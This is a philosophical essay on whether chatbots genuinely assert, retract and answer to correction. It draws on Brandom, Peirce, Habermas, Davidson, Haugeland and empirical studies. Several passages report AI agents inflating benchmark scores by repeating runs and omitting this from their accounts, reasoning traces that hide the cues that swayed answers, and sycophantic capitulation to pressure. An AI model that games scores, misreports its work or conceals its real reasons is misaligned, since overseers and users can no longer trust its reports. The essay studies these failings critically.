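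According to Sambrotta, language models only match patterns, learning which words are likely to follow which. Children learn to talk among people who correct them and so hold them answerable for what they say. Fine-tuning also involves correction, but Sambrotta sees it as calibration, which adjusts a model without holding it answerable. He accepts that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but classes their outputs as simulated assertions. He suggests the term "degenerate speech acts" for communication that has the form of assertion but was not made by anyone capable of undertaking the commitment an assertion involves.

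The appeal to statistics is the weaker part of this argument. In *If God Looked Into AIs*, Sambrotta (2023) himself follows Wittgenstein in holding that rule-following does not depend on what is inside a speaker. A teacher can tell whether a pupil has learned to continue a series, for example, without examining the pupil's brain. If this is right, the fact that a model computes probabilities cannot show that it fails to follow rules, just as facts about nerve cells could not show this about the pupil.

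The social part of the argument is stronger. When engineers fine-tune a model, they need not treat it as having undertaken any commitment. But then whether machines can make genuine assertions depends on how people treat them, and on whether that treatment is appropriate. Brandom allows that people's attitudes create commitments, but having the attitude can't be enough. Otherwise, a driver who curses his car for breaking down would give it obligations. Brandom's account therefore needs some limit on who or what can be bound. Sambrotta's earlier paper bases the limit on whether a system can learn from being held responsible. He doubts that present machines can, because they cannot appreciate punishment or reward.

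Behaviour can show where a machine falls short, even if, as Sambrotta insists, it can't settle the question alone. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) treated a language model's initial position as a bundle of commitments, then tested it by pushing the discussion towards morally loaded words and stipulating an empirical finding that clashed with one of the model's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it did not clearly own its withdrawals, and anyone keeping score would have found it hard to tell which commitments it had given up. Muhammad concludes that such explanations are tools within the human space of reasons, and not yet clearly the work of a participant. A politician might do no better in the same test, but people would still hold her to what she had said before.

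### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The reason a chatbot gives for a claim may have played no part in how it reached that claim. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and readers naturally take this as a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have tested whether it is by introducing something that sways the answer and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

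Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions. In one test, they put worked examples before each question and arranged them so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the new question too, and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Across thirteen kinds of task, planted cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

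In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Both models came out in early 2025, and the figures may be quite different for the models of late 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as "far from settled".

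These experiments show that written reasoning can omit something that influenced the model's answer. The reasoning it does include may still have influenced the answer, because a hint might only decide between two answers that the model already had some grounds for. Stated reasons can also be good even when they are incomplete. Quanta Magazine reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, and a proof is valid if its steps hold, regardless of how the model found them.

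People also give reasons that did not influence them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. Yet a shopper who said that the right-hand pair was the best made was certainly asserting something. If giving a false account of one's reasoning ruled out assertion, much of human conversation would not count as assertion.

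On Brandom's account, a reason can justify a claim even if it isn't what first led the speaker to make it, as long as it supports the claim and the speaker is entitled to it. If Nadia had guessed that the wire was copper and weighed it afterwards, the weight would still justify what she said. It matters more whether she would give up the claim if the reason failed. Suppose Tom shows that her scales are broken, and she finds another reason, and then another, with no loss of confidence. He could refute every reason she gave and she would still make the same claim. Researchers can test a chatbot for the same fault by taking away the reason it gave and checking whether its answer changes.

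The agents in Epoch AI's test inflated their scores by repeating training runs. Unlike the shoppers, who did not know what had swayed them, the agents had the relevant fact in their own written reasoning but left most or all of it out of the account they gave to others.

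## Claims that answer to others and to the facts

When Tom found the delivery note, he argued with Nadia that the wire was aluminium, because both of them assumed that it could not be aluminium for him and copper for her. Not everything people say conflicts in this way. If Tom orders fish and Nadia orders soup, they have nothing to argue about. But someone who asserts something presents it as correct for everybody, so anyone may test it, including strangers. A test can show that she is wrong even when everyone she knows agrees with her, because their agreement does not change the facts.

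### Peirce on responsibility and inquiry

In a passage from 1908, which Boyd and Heney discuss in *Rascals, Triflers, and Pragmatists*, Peirce argues that every genuine assertion carries a little of the liability of a sworn statement, because a speaker who wants to be believed must give her hearer a reason to believe her. He would have none if she could lie without losing anything, even his good opinion. For example, people don't rely on "I am perfectly delighted to see you", because there is no penalty for saying it falsely.

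Boyd and Heney draw four conditions for assertion from Peirce's writings. An assertion needs a speaker and at least a possible hearer, and it must express a proposition. The speaker must feel compelled to accept that proposition and try to make her hearer share the compulsion. She must also take responsibility for the proposition's truth. The hearer may be whoever finds a message in a bottle, or the speaker's future self, since Peirce counted solitary judgments as assertions. Read strictly, the compulsion condition excludes lies. Peirce's 1895 wording fits lies more easily, because it has the speaker give her hearer evidence that she believes something, and a liar gives false evidence.

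Taking responsibility for the truth of a claim is demanding on Peirce's view of truth. He held that a true opinion is one that would survive all the evidence and scrutiny inquirers could bring to it, whether or not they ever finish. He also thought that an experimenter understands an assertion as a prediction that a certain test, if carried out, will lead to a certain experience. Nadia's claim about the wire implies that anybody who weighs and measures a piece of it will find that it has the density of copper, so she is answerable for the results of measurements that nobody has made yet.

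Anyone whose claims answer to the facts has reason to accept fallibilism, because she cannot be sure that her claims will pass the next test. She can still make proper assertions. A speaker who says "The wire is copper, though like anyone I sometimes make mistakes" asserts that the wire is copper and admits only that she is fallible in general. A speaker who says "The wire is copper, but it may well be aluminium" doubts her claim about this wire, and so withdraws most of it. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is only a general admission, since the same notice appears under an answer about the capital of Chad and under a guess at a stranger's birthday.

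Peirce thought that inquiry corrects itself because many people take part in it. His example in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) is the speed of light. One investigator times the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, another studies small shifts in the apparent positions of stars, and another uses laboratory apparatus. Their first results differ, but they converge as each investigator improves his method. The results converge because the methods have different faults, and because the investigators treat a difference in their results as a sign of error.

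Peirce's theory of signs suggests a reason to think that chatbots take no part in this process. He distinguished symbols, such as words, which have their meaning by convention; icons, such as maps, which resemble what they stand for; and indices, such as weathervanes, which have a real connection with what they stand for. According to Boyd and Heney, he held that a proposition needs both an index and an icon. A follower of Peirce could argue that a chatbot has mastered only symbols. A model that works only from old text lacks the weathervane's connection with the wind, so it will describe today's wind in the same words whichever way it is blowing.

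The argument is weak on icons, since Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board matches the structure of a real game. It is right about indices when a model has only its training text, but not when an agent reads a wind gauge before reporting, because the report then changes with the wind. But responding to the wind doesn't amount to taking responsibility for a claim, since a weathervane also responds to it.

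### Habermas's three claims

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made the exchange of reasons central to his account of rationality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that he distinguished reasoning aimed at mutual understanding from reasoning aimed merely at success. On his account, a speaker who wants to reach an understanding claims at once that what she says is true, that it is right for her to say it, and that she is sincere. If a doctor tells a patient in a crowded waiting room, "Your test was positive," the patient can object to any of these three claims.

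| Claim | The patient's objection | How the doctor could make the claim good |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | "The laboratory mixed up the samples" | Produce evidence, such as a second test |
| Rightness | "You shouldn't tell me that in front of strangers" | Defend a rule for such cases that everyone affected could accept |
| Sincerity | "You're only trying to frighten me" | Go on acting as someone who believed the result would act |

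The doctor can't establish her sincerity by argument alone, because a liar could give the same arguments. She also has to act consistently with what she says. Lies, too, depend on these expectations, since a lie works only if the hearer assumes the speaker means what she says.

*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) argues that chatbots only appear to make such claims. Each claim rests on one of three relations that Habermas thought speakers have to a shared world: to nature, to other people, and to their own inner lives. Monti argues that a chatbot's text comes from none of these relations, because its claims about nature derive from claims in its training text, it is not a peer of the people it converses with, and it has no inner states to express.

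Monti's argument is least convincing about truth and sincerity. An agent that runs a program and reports the result has a source besides its training text. Habermas's test of sincerity is consistency, and researchers have applied a version of it to chatbots by comparing their answers with and without pressure. The results were mixed, but Monti's view makes it hard to describe what a chatbot would have done by passing. The argument about rightness is stronger, because a chatbot has no obvious standing among the people who must agree on a rule.

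Monti also points out that adapting to a conversation is different from governing oneself by reasons. A chatbot can correct a mistake or change its style when a user objects, but if its developer has banned certain words, it cannot contest the ban and revise it. A civil servant bound by secrecy can't lift the rule either, but she can campaign against it, resign, or break it and accept the consequences. A chatbot can produce arguments against a rule, but it has no way to change the rule through them, partly because of the institutions around it.

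Monti concludes that chatbots are "linguistic machines", which perform like participants in a discussion without being agents in it. Better explanations would help. For instance, if a chatbot could show which training sources most influenced its answer, a user would get the kind of account that people owe one another. Monti still finds the exchange one-sided, because it may convince the user of something without convincing the chatbot of anything.

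Habermas expected a speaker's claims to be acceptable to everyone under suitable conditions. The American philosopher Richard Rorty doubted that ordinary speakers aim for this. He thought that people justify what they say to particular audiences, and that also aiming at truth would make no difference to what they do.

### Speakers who see no fault in disagreement

In *Truth as Convenient Friction*, published in 2003, the Australian philosopher Huw Price set out to show what difference the truth norm makes. Price (2026) recalls presenting the first version at a workshop with Rorty in 1999. The essay uses versions of the belief, justification and truth norms. Under its justification norm, a speaker needs only grounds that are adequate by her own standards.

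He then imagines a community that has the belief and justification norms but not the truth norm, so nobody does wrong just by asserting something false. Its members make what he calls "merely opinionated assertions". They criticise one another for insincerity and for holding opinions without grounds. Suppose one of them says that the village well is dry and another says that it is full. If both are sincere and each has good grounds by her own standards, neither has done anything wrong, and they leave the disagreement there, much as Tom and Nadia do with their different orders in a restaurant.

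Under the truth norm, when two people disagree, at least one of them must be at fault. This is the friction in Price's title. It makes people uncomfortable enough to argue, and arguing often shows them who was wrong. Price concludes that the norm does affect practice, and that a practice without it would fall well short of assertion as we know it.

Without this norm, a thirsty woman would still have reason to compare her neighbour's opinion with her own, since she wants water. But she would be using her neighbour as she might use a gauge. The neighbour, who has a full jug at home, would have no reason to reconsider her opinion and would not be accountable for it. *Truth's dialectical role* (2024) identifies a different gap. On its account, people use the concept of truth to accept or reject a speaker's authority, rather than to express approval or disapproval of what she asserted. Without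 the norm, the villagers would then lack a way to treat one another as authorities about the well.

Suppose a chatbot tells one user that a medicine is safe to take with grapefruit juice and tells another that it isn't. Both answers could be right if, for example, the users asked about different doses. Monti cites research in which models' answers to questions of value shifted with language and context, and a suggestion that a model is better thought of as a superposition of cultural perspectives than as an individual with values. But if the two users asked the same question about the medicine, at least one answer is false.

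Whether the chatbot resembles Price's villagers depends on whether both answers came from the same speaker. If they did, that speaker has contradicted itself, and even the villagers would object, since nobody's own grounds can support both answers. If each conversation has its own speaker, the two have merely disagreed, and the resemblance depends on whether they would see that as a fault. A user can test this by pasting one answer into the other conversation. Unlike the villagers, a modern chatbot will usually reply that the answers conflict and try to work out which is correct.

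The resemblance is closer when nobody does this, and the two answers coexist without affecting each other. People are also unaware of most of those who disagree with them, but they eventually meet some. With a chatbot, it is mostly users who notice the conflict, and engineers who treat it as a defect and try to remove it.

### Davidson on surprise

Price's friction arises only when speakers disagree. A village in which everyone wrongly believed that the well was full would feel none, at least until somebody lowered a bucket. Donald Davidson tried to show that answering to other people and answering to the facts are connected, and Price reports that the philosopher Yvonne Huetter-Almerigi has related his own view to Davidson's argument. The fullest early version is in "Rational Animals", an essay that Davidson (2001) reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*. It has four premises:

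1. A creature that wants, fears or intends anything must have a whole network of beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs must have the concept of a belief.
3. To have the concept of a belief is to grasp the difference between what one believes and what is so.
4. Only communication in language gives a creature a grasp of that difference.

It follows that only creatures with language have beliefs. Davidson supports the second premise with an example. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised, he must do more than drop one belief and form another. He must also come to believe that his earlier belief was false. A creature without the concept of a belief could be startled but not surprised in this way. Davidson thinks that anything with a general stock of beliefs must be open to such surprises.

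Davidson offers an analogy for the fourth premise. Someone bolted to the ground can tell which direction an object is in but not how far away it is, and needs a second viewpoint to locate it. Similarly, two speakers who respond to the same thing and to each other can locate what they are talking about and notice when one of them gets it wrong. Davidson calls this triangulation. He admits that he does not know how to prove the premise, but says he has no idea how else a creature could arrive at the concept of objective truth.

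Animals and infants raise difficulties for most of the argument. Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a maple instead, but the dog barks at the oak. Malcolm thought the dog obviously believed the cat was in the oak. Davidson asks whether the dog also believed the cat was in the oldest tree in sight, which was the same oak, and whether it had any of the general beliefs about trees needed for its belief to be about a tree. Hurley disputes Davidson's first premise in *Making sense of animals*, arguing that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality". A dog's reasons may be coherent and leave room for mistakes within one kind of situation, even if the dog can't use them to reason about everything else.

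The second premise looks vulnerable too. Suppose an infant reaches under a cushion for a ball, finds nothing and looks behind the chair. She has changed her expectation in light of the facts, but it is hard to see why she must also have had a thought about her earlier thought. Davidson would say that she never had a belief, but that assumes what he set out to show. The third premise is close to a definition, and infants are not counterexamples to it.

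Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) provides evidence against the fourth. Fifteen-month-old infants watched a woman who had not seen a toy being moved. They looked longer when she reached for the toy's real position than when she reached for the old one, as if they expected her to act on her mistake. Attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed success, and expecting where someone will reach may not amount to judging that she is wrong. Davidson discusses an imaginary case, due to Donald Weiss, in which a clever creature named Arthur grows up alone. Arthur fails to hammer out a strange metal, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up and builds a hotter fire. Davidson agrees that the case depends on whether Arthur was surprised. If he was, a creature without language or company has learned that it was mistaken.

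The argument is therefore too strong when applied to belief in general, but it is more convincing when applied to assertion, because someone who could not understand "You're wrong about that" could hardly put a claim forward for others to test.

Chatbots are in nearly the opposite position to Malcolm's dog, since they have language but many of them have little contact with the things they describe. Davidson leaves open whether computers' origin is all that prevents them from being rational. He discusses a heat-seeking missile, which an ignorant observer might think wants to destroy an aeroplane. Its designers' desire to destroy the aeroplane, and their relevant beliefs, explain its behaviour better. This explanation is harder to apply to an agent that finds and repairs a fault in a program its engineers have never seen, because none of them had the belief that would explain the repair.

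Triangulation instead requires an object that both parties can respond to. If a user sends a photograph of a bird, the chatbot calls it a cormorant, and the user points out the shape of its bill, then the user, the chatbot and the bird form at least the outline of Davidson's triangle. If only the user can see the bird, the triangle lacks the side that connects the chatbot to it.

### Haugeland on caring about getting it right

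The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that even a whole community of speakers is not enough for objectivity. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical study of his book *Having Thought*, explains the problem with greetings. Whatever everyone in a group treats as a proper greeting is a proper greeting, so they cannot all be wrong about it. They can all be wrong about whether an animal is a deer. Haugeland's argument that this requires caring runs roughly as follows:

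1. A claim is about an object only if the object could show the claim to be wrong, even if everybody accepted it.
2. It can do this only if some standard rules out certain combinations of findings.
3. A standard rules nothing out unless someone holds to it when findings conflict.
4. Holding to it in this way requires caring whether one has got things right.

Suppose a walker sees a deer across a field, comes closer and sees a cow. The two sightings conflict only given the principle that deer do not turn into cows. Without it, there might have been a deer and then a cow. With it, several close sightings of a cow can together show that the distant sighting of a deer was mistaken. If the walker gave up the principle whenever it caused trouble, she could keep every sighting, and none of them could count as an error.

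Haugeland thought that science works the same way. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis, 2006), he explains that scientists put their theories at risk, because a theory allows only some of the results an experiment could produce. Someone who didn't "give a damn" about a clash between theory and result could not be a scientist. Scientists usually resolve the clash by finding a mistake. Occasionally they can't, and then they have to face giving up the theory itself, which Haugeland regarded as a deeper kind of responsibility.

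*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland leaves too little room for the standards themselves to be wrong. If all cats turned out to be robots, he would have to conclude that there had never been any cats. It is more natural to conclude that there were cats and people had been wrong about what they are. This seems right, but it requires changing his view of standards, not the four premises. People who hold to a standard can accept that it may be false.

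Malcolm's dog easily meets the first premise, since the cat would still be in the maple even if every dog in the street barked at the oak. Infants look longer at a toy that appears to pass through a solid shelf, which suggests that they have the sort of standards the second premise requires. The third premise is harder for infants to meet, because they soon look away and leave the conflict unresolved. But a dog that saw the cat run towards the oak and then smells it at the maple may well follow the scent and stop barking at the oak.

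The dog example counts most against the fourth premise, because the dog cares about catching the cat and not about having been right. Its concern with catching the cat may be enough to make it sort out conflicting signs. Haugeland could answer that the dog would be content with any error that fed it, whereas a scientist would not accept a false theory merely because it brought her funding. This shows that scientists have a concern that dogs lack, but not that a creature needs this concern before its states can be about anything.

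### Erring, knowing that one may err, and minding

Davidson and Haugeland point to three ways in which something can be fallible: it can make mistakes, represent that it may have made one, and care about having made one. It is not clear that a broken thermometer is fallible even in the first way. Toribio, revising Haugeland's view, distinguishes malfunction from two kinds of misrepresentation. A system misrepresents "mindlessly" if it is working properly but is not responsible for the mistake, and commits a "cognitive error" if it is responsible.

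Language models can err, as when an internal state misrepresents a singular subject as plural, but this doesn't show that a model represents that it may be wrong. The words "I may be mistaken" are poor evidence of that if the model adds them to every answer. The models tested by Kalai and colleagues provided better evidence by abstaining more often when errors were penalized more heavily, although they still answered too often.

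Minding is the hardest of the three to find in a machine. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) revisits Haugeland's work in light of language models and treats care and the capacity for responsibility as conditions of understanding anything. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the person they are talking to, which is a way of respecting her. Almotahari holds that we ought to return such respect, but that we do not owe it to language models.

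Caring whether a claim is true cannot be a condition of every assertion. A gossip who tells the whole street that a neighbour is bankrupt, without caring whether he is, has still asserted it. Haugeland's defender could reply that the gossip is capable of caring, or that his words depend on a practice that more careful people maintain. The second reply would allow machines to make assertions too, since their words depend on the same people. The first leaves open whether machines can, because it depends on whether they are capable of caring.

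Haugeland was confident that computers differ from people because people can refuse to follow a rule, while a computer cannot refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. He considered the objection that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule, and dismissed it as absurd, "and even vile". That is more a conviction than an argument. Chatbots now refuse many of their users' instructions. The fact that training produced these refusals does not obviously settle the matter, since upbringing shapes a person's conscience too. A machine's conduct could provide at least some evidence if the machine kept trying to resolve a conflict between its findings when a false answer would have earned the same reward.

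### Checking by search, experiment and debate

Agents can already test claims, including their own. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduces a system that splits a long answer into single statements, looks each one up with a search engine and judges whether the results support it. On about 16,000 statements, it agreed with human raters 72% of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers judged the system right in 76. However, a search mainly compares a claim with what other people have published, so a false claim will pass if they have all copied the same mistake.

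Experiments bring an agent closer to the facts only if the agent lets the results count against it. The agents in Epoch AI's test ran real experiments, but their repeated runs removed most of the risk that a bad result would show their methods to be useless. In Haugeland's terms, they carried out the steps of a test without sticking their necks out. They could represent this fault in their own work, but they did not act as if it mattered.

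When an agent won't test its own claims, other people need to be able to test them. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, make falsifiability one of three properties that a trustworthy agent must have, alongside competence and good intellectual conduct. They leave aside whether an agent has justified beliefs, because the agent has the same effect on what people believe either way.

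Debate between machines is an attempt to build something like Peirce's community of inquirers. Several models answer a question, criticise one another's answers and then answer again. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, report that early work found improvements in mathematics and factual questions, but that later studies traced most of the gain to majority voting. Voting can help without any discussion. If three models each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right with probability

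0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If five models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. If the models always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they were trained on the same text, voting does not improve accuracy. Peirce's investigators did better because their methods had different faults.

The discussion itself may do little to improve the models' answers. According to Giovannelli and Kent, the models' beliefs in an ordinary debate form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value equals the present one. On average, then, another round of argument does not make a model more likely to be right unless something outside the exchange pushes it towards the truth. The models respond to one another's claims, but the debate need not include any check of those claims against the facts. Models also tend to grow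 more confident from round to round instead of better calibrated.

Giovannelli and Kent propose a more structured debate for questions that have no agreed answer. Each agent keeps an explicit record of its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and gives each of them a strength between 0 and 1. No claim may be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on, so a successful attack on a piece of evidence also weakens the claims that rest on it. The strength of the agent's whole position is

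average strength of its claims × *n*/(*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of claims it has not retracted. An agent with claims of strength 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a position of strength 0.525. If it retracts the weak claim, this rises to 0.6, so the system rewards it for giving up what it can't defend. But if it then adds another claim of strength 0.9, the figure rises again to 0.675, although it has found no new support for the first two.

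The agents assign these strengths themselves, and Giovannelli and Kent rely on opponents to attack any that are inflated. A separate model adjudicates using a system of logic and ethics that the user chooses. In their experiments, the adjudicator's values determined the overall course of the debate. That may be acceptable in ethics, where no measurement can settle the matter, but two agents debating whether Nadia's wire is copper would do better to ask somebody to weigh it.

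## Being corrected by others

If somebody weighs the wire and finds that most of it is aluminium, Nadia should take back what she said. Philosophers call this retraction, which means withdrawing an earlier assertion and the commitments that came with it. She then no longer has to defend the claim, and Tom can't tell customers that it must be right because she said so.

MacFarlane (2005), in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, considers three things a speaker might commit herself to by asserting something: withdrawing the claim if someone shows it to be untrue, giving grounds for it if someone properly challenges it, and accepting responsibility if someone acts on it and it proves untrue. He is not sure that the duty to give grounds applies outside philosophy seminars, since a person who can't answer objections but sticks to her claim may still be asserting it. He thinks everyone should accept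 the duty to withdraw. If a speaker kept conceding that what she had said was untrue and announcing that she stood by it anyway, other people would stop treating her words as assertions, though they might still learn from them, as they learn from a dog's whining that it wants food.

A politician who never admits a mistake still talks as if a refutation would oblige her to withdraw her claim. She denies that anyone has refuted her, so she is not a counterexample. A chatbot that prints "You're right, I was mistaken" and repeats the error three messages later is closer to MacFarlane's speaker.

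Ball, in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*, uses retraction to argue that every assertion creates a commitment. Retraction can't undo a past act of asserting, so it must end something that the act began and that has lasted since. Ball identifies this as the speaker's commitment. Retraction ends the commitment only from that moment on, so if Tom sold the wire as copper before Nadia retracted, he can still complain to her about that. The argument doesn't help to show that chatbots undertake commitments, because it starts from the fact that speakers can retract, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot's "I take that back" withdraws anything.

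### Taking back, apologising and giving in

Suppose a railway clerk tells a traveller that the last train leaves at ten, when it leaves at nine. She notices her mistake and tells the next traveller "nine". This doesn't retract her first answer, and the first traveller still plans to catch a train at ten. If she had written the time on a noticeboard, rubbing it off wouldn't be a retraction either. Many chatbots let a user delete an answer and generate another, which is like rubbing out the time, since the new answer doesn't take back the old one.

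Apologising also differs from retracting. The clerk can say she is sorry about the traveller's wasted evening and still insist that the timetable lists the last train at ten. Kukla (2023) points out in *The Ethics of Retraction* that people apologise to someone in particular, whereas a retraction changes the speaker's standing with everybody. Kukla also distinguishes retracting from updating. If the railway moves the last train from ten to nine next month, the clerk will start saying "nine", but she will have no reason to take back what she says now.

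On Kukla's account, a retraction succeeds only if the speaker convincingly stops relying on the claim and the people it affects accept that she has. If the clerk mutters "Fine, nine, if you like" and goes on selling tickets for a ten o'clock train, she has given in to the traveller without retracting. But people can also give in by retracting. In 1633, under threat from the Inquisition, Galileo publicly took back his claim that the Earth moves. Kukla allows that people can retract claims they still believe, so this was still a retraction, whatever his reason for it. A chatbot that drops a correct answer under pressure might also be retracting it, though for a bad reason.

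Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that users accept a chatbot's "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction, not just as more text. Petruzella concludes that people treat chatbots as informants, whose word they can challenge or trust, and that treating them this way carries obligations. The observation seems right, but, as Petruzella notes, companies design chatbots to apologise and correct themselves, which encourages this response. Users' acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is committed to what it says.

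### "Are you sure?"

Being open to correction requires the ability to yield to good reasons and hold firm against bad ones. A clerk who gave a different train time whenever a traveller looked doubtful would be as useless as one who never changed the answer. Kukla makes a similar point about conversation generally. If nobody could retract what they had said, people's commitments would not respond to reasons, and if retracting were too easy, nobody could count on anything others said.

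Counting how often a model changes its answers does not measure either ability. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Laban and colleagues found that a bare "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and then, when challenged, changes its right and wrong answers at that same rate. It will correct about 9 mistakes and change about 37 right answers to wrong ones, so its score will fall to about 52.

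The question gives no evidence about the answer, but people tend to ask it when they suspect a mistake, so it may be reasonable to think again. *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes a similar explanation, in which fine-tuning teaches models to infer from a challenge that they were wrong. This inference misleads a model whenever the challenger would have asked the same question about a correct answer.

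Researchers usually call this behaviour sycophancy, agreeing with a user because the user wants it and not because the evidence supports it. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found more of it in larger models and in models fine-tuned on people's ratings, and that later work traced it partly to raters who reward agreement. The paper also criticises most of the tests because the simulated user both disagrees and names a rival answer, so a model that switches may be yielding to the disagreement or just adopting the answer it was given.

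*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested eleven wordings of a challenge, each on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions, and found that models gave in more often to more aggressive ones. One wording, "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately", gives a model no reason to change its answer except the user's anger. But another, "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong", gives the sort of reason Tom had when he found the delivery note. The study's overall rate is an average over all eleven wordings, so it combines giving in to pressure with trusting a report.

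Other tests present models with arguments. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested whether models that had answered correctly would change their answers when shown plausible model-written arguments for wrong ones. They did so more often on questions about moral disputes, security studies and law than on questions about mathematics. This may be because a model can check a mathematical argument line by line, whereas a bad argument about law can look much like a good one. Some models were good at both resisting such arguments and producing them, and ordinary accuracy scores did not capture differences in either ability.

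A fair test would count good and bad changes separately. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qu and colleagues kept the model's first answer in the conversation, added the opinions of six simulated peers, and scored each revision as harmful or beneficial. A fair test also needs a comparison without any pressure, because models often answer the same question differently when asked twice.

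### How much contrary advice should count

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) included such a comparison in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* and also calculated how much the advice should have influenced the model. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, and worked out its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. Then they described an adviser, supposedly another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% (chance) and 100%. The adviser agreed, disagreed, or had its answer blanked out. Gemma then answered again, with its original answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced by "xx" in the others.

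Suppose Gemma's confidence in its answer is *c*, the adviser is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. If the adviser disagrees, Gemma's confidence in its original answer should become

*c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*]

This is above one half only when *c* is greater than *a*, so Gemma should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than it was. The table compares this rule with what Gemma did when its original answer was hidden.

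| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if its confidence is below | Usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma should have ignored contrary advice that was only as accurate as a coin toss, but it usually switched its answer when its confidence was below 0.77. Across all levels of advice accuracy, contrary advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect. The curves that Kumaran and colleagues fitted are more gradual than the sharp thresholds they describe, below which Gemma switches and above which it keeps its answer. With the slopes they report, confidence has to rise by about 0.24 to 0.37 for the rate of switching to fall from 90% to 10% of its maximum. That is a large part of the range, since a model's confidence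 in the likelier of two options is always at least 0.5.

Gemma changed its answer after contrary advice 39% of the time when it could see its original answer, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 0.21, although the answer gave it no new information about the city. On an easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes showed Gemma a wrong answer as if it were its own. It changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw.

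Kumaran and colleagues attribute the models' stubbornness to a drive to stay consistent with prior commitments. But having made a claim gives a model no extra reason to think it true. The trials that hid Gemma's first answer don't show retraction, because Gemma had no record of an earlier claim to take back. When it switched, it was only giving a different answer the second time. GPT-4o showed both the stubbornness and the oversensitivity to contrary advice. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may weigh advice better.

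*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models could retract their own wrong answers but rarely did. They didn't retract when their internal states represented the wrong answer as correct, and altering those states changed whether they retracted. This is some of the best evidence that a model's "I was wrong" can depend on something like a belief. It also suggests that retractions are rare because a model that wrongly represents Moundou as the capital of Chad, for example, has no reason of its own to retract that answer, so someone else has to provide one.

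### A rule for accepting corrections

Engineers can also build a policy on corrections into the software around a model. The system in Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, keeps a store of beliefs, each with a confidence between 0 and 1 and a label for its origin, such as the model itself, a retrieved document or a user. When a user tries to correct a stored belief, the system applies a simple rule:

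accept the correction if confidence in the belief is below 0.75, or if a retrieved document supports the correction; otherwise keep the belief

Suppose the system believes with confidence 0.9 that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad, and a user insists that it is Moundou. The confidence is above 0.75 and no document supports Moundou, so the system rightly keeps its belief. Now suppose it believes with confidence 0.9 that the capital is Moundou, and a user tells it the truth. If it can find a document that names N'Djamena as the capital, it accepts the correction and prints an admission that it was wrong; otherwise it keeps the false belief.

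The system makes the opposite mistake when its confidence is low. If it holds with confidence 0.6 that the capital is N'Djamena, it will accept "Moundou" from any user, even if its own documents give N'Djamena. Cochinescu acknowledges that a hostile user could rewrite any weakly held belief in this way. An accepted correction enters the store with a confidence of 0.85, which is above the threshold, so a user who misled the system and later admitted it could not undo the damage without a supporting document.

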